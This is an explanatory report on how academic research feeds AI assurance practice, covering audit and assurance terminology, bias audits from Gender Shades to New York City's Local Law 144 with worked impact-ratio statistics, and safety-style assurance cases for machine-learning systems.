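# The role of academic research in building AI assurance practice and the AI assurance industry

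## What AI assurance is and where research enters it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. The term comes from accountancy, where an outside accountant examines a company's figures so that investors do not have to take the company's word. It spread to cyber security and quality management, and later to AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) includes techniques ranging from impact assessments, in which people judge in advance whom a system might harm and how, to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that software meets a stated requirement. Bias audits and compliance audits fall between the two.

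Accountancy and consulting firms, specialist start-ups and regulators all carry out AI assurance, and there is now a commercial market for it. The role of academic researchers is less settled. They devise measures and tests, uncover risks, advise governments and teach future practitioners, and some carry out assurance themselves. How much of their work reaches practice, and how it changes on the way, varies considerably across the field.

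### Trust and trustworthiness

*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, published in December 2021 by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, set out the case for an assurance industry. It starts by distinguishing trust, an attitude that people hold, from trustworthiness, which is whether the object of that attitude deserves it. A hospital may trust software that misjudges sick patients, and people come to harm. It may also distrust and turn down software that would have helped them, and lose the benefit without noticing. CDEI's goal was "justified trust", where people trust a system and the system merits it. On this view, a publicity campaign that made the public more comfortable with a bad product would count as a failure. The distinction has academic origins, and CDEI cited the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, broadcast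 by the BBC.

Two obstacles stand in the way. The first, which CDEI called an information problem, is finding out reliably and consistently whether the system is trustworthy. The second is a communication problem, because the people who must decide whether to rely on the system seldom have the expertise to read the raw evidence. A developer with excellent test results that no hospital manager can interpret has dealt only with the information problem. A badge with no tests behind it is easy to understand but gives the manager no evidence that the system is trustworthy.

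Commercial incentives make both problems worse. CDEI observed that many services then on sale dealt mainly with the most visible risks to a company's reputation, and it warned of "ethics washing", in which a company commissions only the checks likely to flatter it.

### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

An evaluation measures what a model or system does, such as the share of medical exam questions a chatbot answers correctly, without necessarily judging the result. An audit compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, requires the auditor to have the requirements before the audit begins.

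Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. In accreditation, a body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service examines whether a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. CDEI's phrase for this was "check the checkers". Conformity assessment covers testing, inspection, certification and similar activities that show whether something meets specified requirements. It can end in a negative finding, so the term does not mean approval.

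Researchers disagree on where assurance ends and audit begins. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States distinguish the two by what they examine, when, and for what purpose. In their account, audits look for faults in a system's outcomes, mostly after its release. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working with the staff to improve it. They treat audit as one large component of assurance, and acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

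*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) found the same split among practitioners. The researchers interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington. Several interviewees with experience in fields such as financial services insisted that "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning and that nobody should use it loosely. Others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, but the interviews show that a buyer who orders an "AI audit" from two firms may receive two different things. In the broad usage, assurance is the whole field and audit is one kind of it, so "assurance" can cover both.

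### The five elements of an engagement

CDEI took its model of an assurance "engagement", meaning a single assurance job, from accountants. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international auditing standards, sets out the original model in its *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022). An engagement needs three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a written conclusion.

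Suppose a hospital wants to buy triage software that reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs on arrival in the emergency department and proposes how soon a doctor should see them. The vendor states that the software wrongly ranks at most 2 in every 100 critically ill patients as non-urgent. The hospital's board hires an outside firm to check this claim.

The firm is the practitioner, the vendor is the responsible party because it answers for the tool, and the board and its senior clinicians are the intended users of the firm's report. IAASB lets the responsible party be one of the intended users but never the only one, since assurance is meant to raise someone else's confidence. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), allows for an engagement within one organisation, with management answering for the operations and the board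 reading the report. After the purchase, the hospital could use that arrangement to check how its own emergency department works with the tool. Patients are not among these parties, and although CDEI recognised that affected individuals need to understand enough about such systems to exercise their rights, it gave them no role in demonstrating trustworthiness.

The subject matter has to be identifiable and open to consistent measurement. "The tool is trustworthy" is too vague to meet either condition, but the firm can assess how one named version of the software performs, with the settings the hospital intends to use, on adult patients arriving at the hospital's emergency department. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the vendor measures the tool's performance and the firm examines whether the vendor's statement is materially wrong. In a direct engagement, the firm measures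 performance itself.

Criteria are the benchmarks for the judgement, and they cause the most difficulty in AI. The IAASB asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Overall accuracy, which vendors like to quote, is not relevant to the board's decision. If 50 of every 1,000 arrivals are critically ill, a tool that labels everyone non-urgent is 95 per cent accurate and misses all 50. The share of critically ill patients that the tool misses is relevant but incomplete, because a tool that labels everyone urgent misses nobody and is useless. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, a definition of "critically ill" firm enough that two assessors would sort the same patients in the same way, and perhaps separate limits by age, sex and ethnicity.

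Much of what researchers can offer assurance is help in choosing these measures. According to CDEI, academics had proposed so many ways of measuring bias that practitioners struggled to know what any given result meant. It recommended that standards bodies settle on a smaller number of well-defined measures and leave the acceptable level to each setting. The UK government gave the reason in 2024: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Even with an agreed measure, a test can show that a tool meets its requirements without showing that those requirements are right. CDEI noted that most accidents involving software result from flawed requirements, and comparatively few from errors in coding or testing.

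IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence is generally stronger when it comes from outside the responsible party, when the practitioner obtains it directly, and when it is documented. By these criteria, the vendor's slides about results at another hospital are weak evidence. Running the tool on the hospital's own past records would give the firm better evidence, though its strength would also depend on the number of records. If the records contain 50 critically ill patients and the tool misses one, the observed miss rate of 2 per cent just meets the vendor's claim, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with that result, reaches almost 11 per cent. With 1,000 such patients and 10 misses, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, entirely below the vendor's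 limit. At 50 critically ill patients per 1,000 arrivals, the firm would need about 20,000 records to include 1,000 of them.

The firm's conclusion can offer one of two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the firm reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the tool's miss rate is within the limit. For "limited assurance", it does less work and reports only whether anything has come to its attention that suggests the vendor's statement is materially wrong. A hurried reader could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. If the vendor withholds the data needed for a reasonable-assurance opinion, IAASB does not allow the firm to switch to limited assurance for that reason. A conclusion about a process covers only the period examined, which is a problem for software that the vendor may update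 the following month.

IAASB also separates assurance from consulting more clearly than the Carnegie Mellon group's account does. It treats work that ends in recommendations for the client's own use as consulting, and says a report on that work should avoid the words "assurance" and "audit". By that rule, a constructive review meant to improve the triage tool is assurance only if it also gives someone other than the vendor a conclusion to rely on.

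### Who does the checking

People in the field class assessors as first-, second- or third-party according to their independence. Sources agree that in first-party assessment an organisation checks itself, but they define the other two differently. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does, while a third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Groves and colleagues say a second-party assessor has a contract with the organisation under examination and a third-party assessor does not, though they concede that the line is not always clear in practice. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party.

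The choice of definition changes the label on the same piece of work, as the triage tool shows.

| Who checks the triage tool | ISO/IEC | Groves and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own testers | First party | First party | Not third party |
| A firm that the vendor hires | First party if the vendor controls the work; third party if the firm is independent | Second party | Third party |
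| A firm that the hospital hires | Second party if the hospital controls the work | Third party | Third party |
| University researchers whom neither side hired | Third party | Third party | Third party |

Readers learn little from "third-party assurance" on a brochure unless they know who chose the assessor and who paid. CDEI argued for outside assessors because the business interests of developers and sellers will often make their own assurances, and those of their commercial partners, too weak to justify trust. But outside assessment can fail too. CDEI noted that Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures under test, and that before the 2008 financial crisis credit rating agencies gave their highest grade to mortgage-backed securities that turned out nearly worthless.

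### The place of independent researchers

CDEI's answer to such failures was to spread the work of checking across several groups, including independent researchers. It gave the researchers the tasks of developing new assurance tools and techniques, identifying new risks, and overseeing assurance services. Its main example was Joy Buolamwini's research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on racial and gender bias in commercial AI services, which CDEI said later informed the US government's testing of face-recognition products.

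CDEI took computer security as its model. In that field, independent researchers look for flaws in other people's software, and a responsible company gives them a way to report what they find, which is known as responsible disclosure. Some companies also pay a reward, or bug bounty. CDEI pointed to Microsoft's programme and to a bounty for algorithmic bias that Twitter ran in 2021. It wanted similar arrangements for AI, and thought that companies should give researchers access to systems and that researchers should give more attention to industry's needs. In 2021 it judged the links between researchers and industry "underdeveloped".

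This was a proposal, and it relies heavily on the analogy with security. The analogy fits the search for risks best, but even there it is imperfect. A security flaw is usually easy to demonstrate because the intruder either gets in or does not, whereas a finding that a triage tool treats older patients unfairly depends on a criterion that the vendor can dispute. CDEI itself thought a universal standard of fairness very unlikely. Access is also harder, because a triage tool runs inside a hospital on confidential records, while anyone can buy a phone and attack it at home. The analogy is weakest for the oversight of assurance services, because disclosure schemes and bounties deal with flaws in products and do not let researchers examine the firms that vouched for those products.

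The roles of researcher and assurance provider also overlap. CDEI's scheme lists research bodies separately from assurance providers, but its market survey names research institutions among the organisations that had begun to sell assurance. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, counts independent researchers from universities and civil society as assurance providers. A university group that builds a testing method, sells tests based on it and then reviews other sellers has the kind of conflict of interest that outside checking is meant to remove.

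CDEI hoped the UK would have a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years, by December 2026. In its 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) still called the market "nascent", as CDEI had, though by then it included more than 500 companies. DSIT also reported that assurance providers often struggled to get the information they needed from the firms they examined, and that the UK had few forums for collaborative research on assurance. It promised an £11 million innovation fund in response. CDEI had already warned of the access problem in 2021, saying that companies might refuse outside audits for fear of losing trade secrets.

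Research enters practice by several routes. Legislators turn the methods of university bias studies into legal requirements. Safety engineers contribute the assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. Benchmarks that academics wrote for papers become paid tests of general-purpose models. Researchers try out assurance methods on working systems and sit on the committees that write technical standards, which certification and accreditation depend on. Some start or join assurance firms, and others train practitioners. A few examine the developers of the most capable models or check the work of assurance providers.

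## Bias audits: from university studies to a legal requirement

A bias audit tests whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Academics and journalists were auditing commercial software for bias, mostly without the makers' permission, years before any law required it. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require private employers to commission such audits of the software they use in hiring. The city took the general idea from research and the formula from 1970s employment law. Auditors have borrowed much of their procedure from accountancy.

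### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (2018) did most to make the idea familiar. It was written by Joy Buolamwini, whose work CDEI held up as an example, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They examined services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. The usual test collections could hide failures on darker-skinned faces, because lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one collection and 86 per cent of another. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin that dermatologists use, and grouped the steps into a lighter and a darker half.

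Overall, the three services mislabelled between 6 and 12 per cent of the faces. IBM's service was wrong for 20 per cent of women and 22 per cent of darker-skinned people, but for almost 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. Reporting the results only by sex or only by skin type would have hidden that higher error rate.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini checked whether publicity had made any difference. In August 2018 they ran the same photographs through the same three services, and through those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

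| Service | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies had improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates close to those the three had in 2017. This is good evidence that naming companies leads them to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers used, and the re-test could not distinguish a better product from one tuned to those photographs. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an old version of its product, and that labelling a face's gender is a different task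 from recognising whose face it is.

In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. They measured how often an algorithm wrongly matched two different people (a false match) and how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person, rather than how well it labelled gender. False match rates commonly differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In US police photographs, they were highest for Native Americans and also raised for Black and Asian people. Some algorithms developed in China did not have raised false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests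 that training data is part of the cause.

Like *Gender Shades*, NIST published results by subgroup and by company. It used the race or country of birth on official records instead of skin type, and it tested only the algorithms that developers chose to submit. Amazon did not submit one. It is hard to say how much *Gender Shades* influenced NIST, since US government tests had reported differences by sex and age as early as 2002.

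The programme is now permanent, and developers can submit new algorithms at any time. In 2023 NIST split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, for matching and searching, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, for tasks such as estimating age and detecting faked photographs. NIST publishes results that name the developers and include false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. Its 2024 report on age estimation, a task close to the one Buolamwini and Gebru first examined, found higher errors for women's faces than men's in almost every case. NIST sets no pass mark, so buyers draw their own conclusions from the tables.

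### The impact ratio

Auditors can't count hiring software's mistakes the way they count wrongly matched faces, because nobody knows for certain who would have done the job well. Employment lawyers instead compare how often different groups are selected. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that kept Black workers out of jobs by requiring diplomas and tests that the work did not call for, whatever the company had intended. Lawyers call such an effect disparate impact. In 1978, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which included a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. The employer can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary to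 the business.

The impact ratio is the figure that investigators compare with four-fifths, or 0.8:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a screening tool passes 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women to interview. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. That is below 0.8, so a federal investigator would have reason to look further.

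The ratio of 0.75 is less certain than it appears. Selecting three more women would have made it exactly 0.80. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with a severe disparity and, just barely, with none. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.68 and 0.82. With only 20 men and 10 women, selecting 8 men and 3 women would also give 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1.0 and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.5.

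The Uniform Guidelines deal with this through a test of whether the difference is statistically significant. New York City's rules let the auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. A percentage is a poor safeguard because it ignores how many people are in the group. In the example with 350 applicants, the auditor would have to report a ratio for a group of eight people. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, enough to estimate a 30 per cent selection rate to within about two percentage points.

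Many hiring tools give each candidate a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so they have no selection rate. New York City's draft rules compared the groups' average scores. The final rules use a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the overall median, and divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023), named after the city's law, tested both methods on theoretical examples and real recruitment data and concluded that neither reliably detects bias, because neither accounts for the full distribution of scores.

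An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

The ratio also doesn't measure how well the tool works. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0. In that respect the legal measure is weaker than the one in *Gender Shades*, which compared each answer with the correct one.

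### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 grew out of campaigns by civil rights advocates to expose the algorithms that city agencies used. In 2020, Council member Laurie Cumbo instead sponsored a bill on commercial hiring software. The Council passed it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, issued final rules in April 2023 after two delays.

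An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, which federal employment law also protects.

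The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The final rules define this as the employer relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it override other conclusions. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups wanted the phrase removed because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but industry commenters wanted it kept, and it stayed. As a result, two employers can use the same software and only one of them needs an audit, depending on how each describes its decisions.

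A second weakness came from the limits of the city's authority. The city can regulate employers in New York but not software companies based elsewhere, so the duty falls on the employer, who typically has no access to the model or its training data. The auditor also depends on the software vendor, which the law does not bind.

### The criterion audit

The city's rules set out the calculations but leave much else to the auditor. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also leave open whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process around it.

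In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) proposed filling the gap with what they call a criterion audit. All six work for BABL AI, an audit firm in Iowa, and four also hold university posts. The firm has carried out bias audits under the New York law since 2022, so the paper is both research and an account of the firm's product.

The procedure adapts financial auditing. The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The client then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion on a published list, and the auditor forms a preliminary view. Next the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching the client's staff rerun a calculation or examining communication logs. The auditor then publishes a report that states whether the client met each criterion and gives an overall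 outcome and an opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for the New York law. Eight concern the disparate impact analysis and require the client to justify choices that the ratio alone does not show. In the example above, the client would have to explain why it counted an interview rather than a job offer as "selection", where the 350 records came from, and how it knew each applicant's sex. It would also have to report statistical significance. On the usual test, the gap between 40 and 30 per cent is just short of significant at the 5 per cent level, which a reader could not tell from the posted ratio.

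The other six criteria go beyond what the law requires. Three cover whether someone in the organisation is accountable for bias and has the power to change the product, and three cover whether the client has identified and evaluated the risks. They serve a practical purpose. For example, a risk assessment might show that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor would then know that position in the results affects who gets selected, and could check that the ratio accounts for it.

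The most debatable choice is to have the client run the tests and the auditor review them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who do their own testing may be unable to judge it impartially, and that reviewing is more efficient when the client has an internal audit team. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping seems the more serious worry in this market, because clients can easily choose flattering data and also choose their auditor.

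They describe a market in which little stops an audit firm from making its audits as easy as possible to pass, or an employer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A firm that insists on stricter independence than the law requires risks its business. The law does not require a tool to pass the audit, so a careful auditor's "fail" has no legal effect, and a competitor can sell an audit that reports only the ratios.

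### What researchers found when they checked

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the disclosures the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send later in the process.

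Wright and colleagues explain why these figures can't be read as a compliance rate of about 5 per cent. An employer with no report may use no such software, may have decided that its software is out of scope, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

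The reported results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors had left out a further 20 per cent, mostly for Indigenous groups, under a rule that let them exclude small groups. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

The most likely explanation is that employers published good results and withheld bad ones. Federal law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an employer that posts one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The city can fine employers that post nothing, but only if somebody complains, and by at most $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding results, but auditors had told the *Auditing Work* team about clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors said that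 many, if not most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

That team interviewed 17 people involved in the audits between July 2023 and January 2024. Some of its members had submitted comments on the draft rules, so they were not neutral about the law, though much of their evidence comes from people who earn a living from it. One auditor said the rules barely address how to sample data, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick rows that gave "stellar results". Vendors held back data or pointed to non-disclosure agreements. The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors reported that people still inferred them from names. One client had no gender data and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly half male and half female.

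The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing problems and some certified other people's audits. Two rejected the title of auditor because they wanted to give advice, which they thought an independent auditor should not do. Several offered consulting alongside the audit, and two said it paid better. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

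### Enforcement since 2025

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer and auditor, called the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective" in a published review. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test complaints that state auditors made by phone to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The DCWP had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, and state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential violations.

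*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that sells bias audits, reports that the 32 companies the department reviewed came from lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was checking employers that outside researchers had already found. All 32 had posted an audit, so the review could not catch employers that had posted nothing, which the Cornell study suggests is the bigger problem.

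The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to consult the city's technology office. It declined to investigate all the potential violations the state had found, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to study why so few people complain. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence after the Cornell study, because the law's design makes such evidence almost impossible to collect.

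The department has become more aggressive in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months of a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and in October the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them, though the cases it describes mostly concern pay, pricing and subscriptions. The new division could give the city the technical staff to read a bias audit properly, but it is too early to know whether it will.

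The legal risk of publishing a bad ratio has shifted from federal to state law. An April 2025 order from President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that New York State wrote disparate impact explicitly into its human rights law in December 2025. An employer that keeps using a tool after a poor audit is therefore more exposed in state court, even though the city does not require employers to act on the result.

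In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Illinois amendments also create a duty to notify employees. New York City's law, by contrast, leaves open what happens when an audit's results are poor.

### The research audit and the legal audit

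| | *Gender Shades* and its re-test | NIST's tests | Local Law 144 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to examine | The researchers | Developers, by submitting algorithms | The employer, by judging whether the law applies |
| Whose data | The researchers' photographs | Government photographs | The employer's or vendor's records |
| What readers can compare | Companies, on the same faces | Developers, on the same faces | Groups of applicants to one tool |
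| Who publishes | The researchers | NIST | The employer, on its own website |
| Consequence of a bad result | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, possibly lost sales | None under this law; possible lawsuits under others |

The greatest loss in the move from university studies to legally required audits is probably the auditor's right to choose the target. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, describes outside auditors as choosing systems according to the needs of the people they serve. Buolamwini and Gebru chose products whose makers did not want to be examined, and looked for a failure that nobody had asked about. A Local Law 144 auditor checks a tool chosen by the client for a known harm among groups listed in the rules. This restriction may matter more as hiring tools come to rely on language models. *A Crowd-Audited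 Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that impact ratios and the four-fifths rule still guide established auditing, while the discovery of new harms gets too little attention.

Comparison between tools was also lost, because the city keeps no central register and every audit uses different applicants. A job seeker who found two reports could not tell which tool was fairer. The Cornell students found 18 employer reports but only 13 distinct ones, because some employers posted the same report as their vendor. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn of a similar danger elsewhere, that traditional audit firms may dilute research ideas as they carry out audits under European and British platform laws.

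Still, the narrow form of audit has considerable value. Outsiders could test face-analysis services because anyone could send them photographs. Nobody outside a company has its applicants' records, so a university team working without permission could not have calculated these ratios. A legal duty to audit gives an auditor some access to those records, even if the access is poor.

A fixed formula is also cheap to apply and hard to dispute, and auditors don't have to choose among competing bias measures, a choice that troubled CDEI. The audit firm Eticas has turned the law's tests into a software tool. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes this work and lists problems with data quality and with which groups the law covers. A broad inquiry of the kind Lam and colleagues favour needs auditors with training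 that few people yet have.

The lack of a pass mark is harder to defend, but adding one would not be simple. Groves and colleagues note that critics regard 0.8 as an arbitrary compromise, and with small samples a strict pass mark would fail some fair tools and pass some biased ones. It would also give employers even more reason to choose data that favours them. Wright and colleagues support a pass mark despite its bluntness because, they argue, the present arrangement makes it safer to withhold bad results than to reduce discrimination. Combining a pass mark with a significance test and a public register would meet most of the objections, but a regulator would still need to be able to check the data.

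Research audits do not reliably bring about change either. Birhane and colleagues found that few audits lead to concrete results such as a redesign or a new policy, and *Gender Shades* is famous partly because it did. Despite its faults, the New York law has made some employers examine their software for the first time. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through something like the stages of grief before they accepted their results. One employer told the Cornell team that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. It is unknown whether its applicants are better off, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

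## Assurance cases: a method taken from safety engineering

A New York bias audit produces a set of ratios but doesn't determine whether the tool is good enough to use. Engineers who design aircraft or nuclear plants have to decide that before the system is used, and no formula can decide it for them. They write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case. Academic safety engineers, especially at the University of York in England, adapted the method to machine learning. Since 2024, the companies that train the most capable AI models have also begun to use it, in a looser form that some York engineers think omits its most important part.

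### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement. Evidence consists of facts people can trust, such as test results. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. A case also needs a context, meaning the version of the system, where people will use it and the writer's assumptions.

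Suppose a driverless shuttle bus on a university campus detects pedestrians with a camera and a machine-learning model. Its maker claims that the detector is acceptably safe. The context for this claim is version 4 of the detector on one mapped route, in dry daylight, at no more than 30 km/h. The argument is that the detector can contribute to an injury either by missing a person or by reporting someone who isn't there, which makes the shuttle brake hard and can throw standing passengers to the floor. The maker therefore needs two sub-claims, one for each kind of error.

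The sub-claim about missed people is that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians by the time they are 20 metres away. The shuttle needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h, including half a second to react before braking firmly. The evidence is a test on 3,000 recorded encounters with no misses. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of that size would have no misses only about 5 per cent of the time. The sub-claim about false alarms is that the detector causes at most one needless emergency stop per 1,000 km. The evidence is 5,000 km of driving with a safety driver aboard, during which there was one such stop.

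The gap is that only 40 of the 3,000 recorded encounters involve a wheelchair user. The detector missed none of them, but with so few, the true miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 7 in 100. The sub-claim is about "pedestrians", which includes wheelchair users, so the evidence does not fully support it. The maker could record more encounters, slow the shuttle down or add a laser scanner. A test report alone would have shown 3,000 encounters and no misses, and few readers would have asked who was in them. The best practical reason for writing a case is that someone has to compare the wording of the claim with the evidence.

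Large assurance cases are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. The best-known notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, which puts the main claim at the top with arrows leading down to the evidence.

| Part of the shuttle case | Name in GSN | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is acceptably safe on this route | Goal | Rectangle |
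| Argue over the two kinds of error | Strategy | Parallelogram |
| Test on 3,000 encounters | Solution | Circle |
| Version 4, dry daylight, up to 30 km/h | Context | Box with rounded ends |
| The recordings resemble what the shuttle will meet | Assumption | Ellipse marked "A" |
| The detector sees wheelchair users in time | Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a diamond beneath it |

Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop, who worked at both the consultancy Adelard and City University in London, developed the main rival notation, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. It has fewer shapes and gives each argument its own box.

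An assurance case diagram can look complete even when a step in the argument is missing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite a published case claiming that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The case places evidence directly beneath this claim, with no argument connecting the two. Tests can only sample what a system might do, so a reader needs to know why these tests justify a claim of "no risk".

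### From nuclear licensing to York

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They suited regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator explains how it will meet it, instead of following a list of prescribed parts. Explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and regulations in 1992 required offshore operators to write safety cases too.

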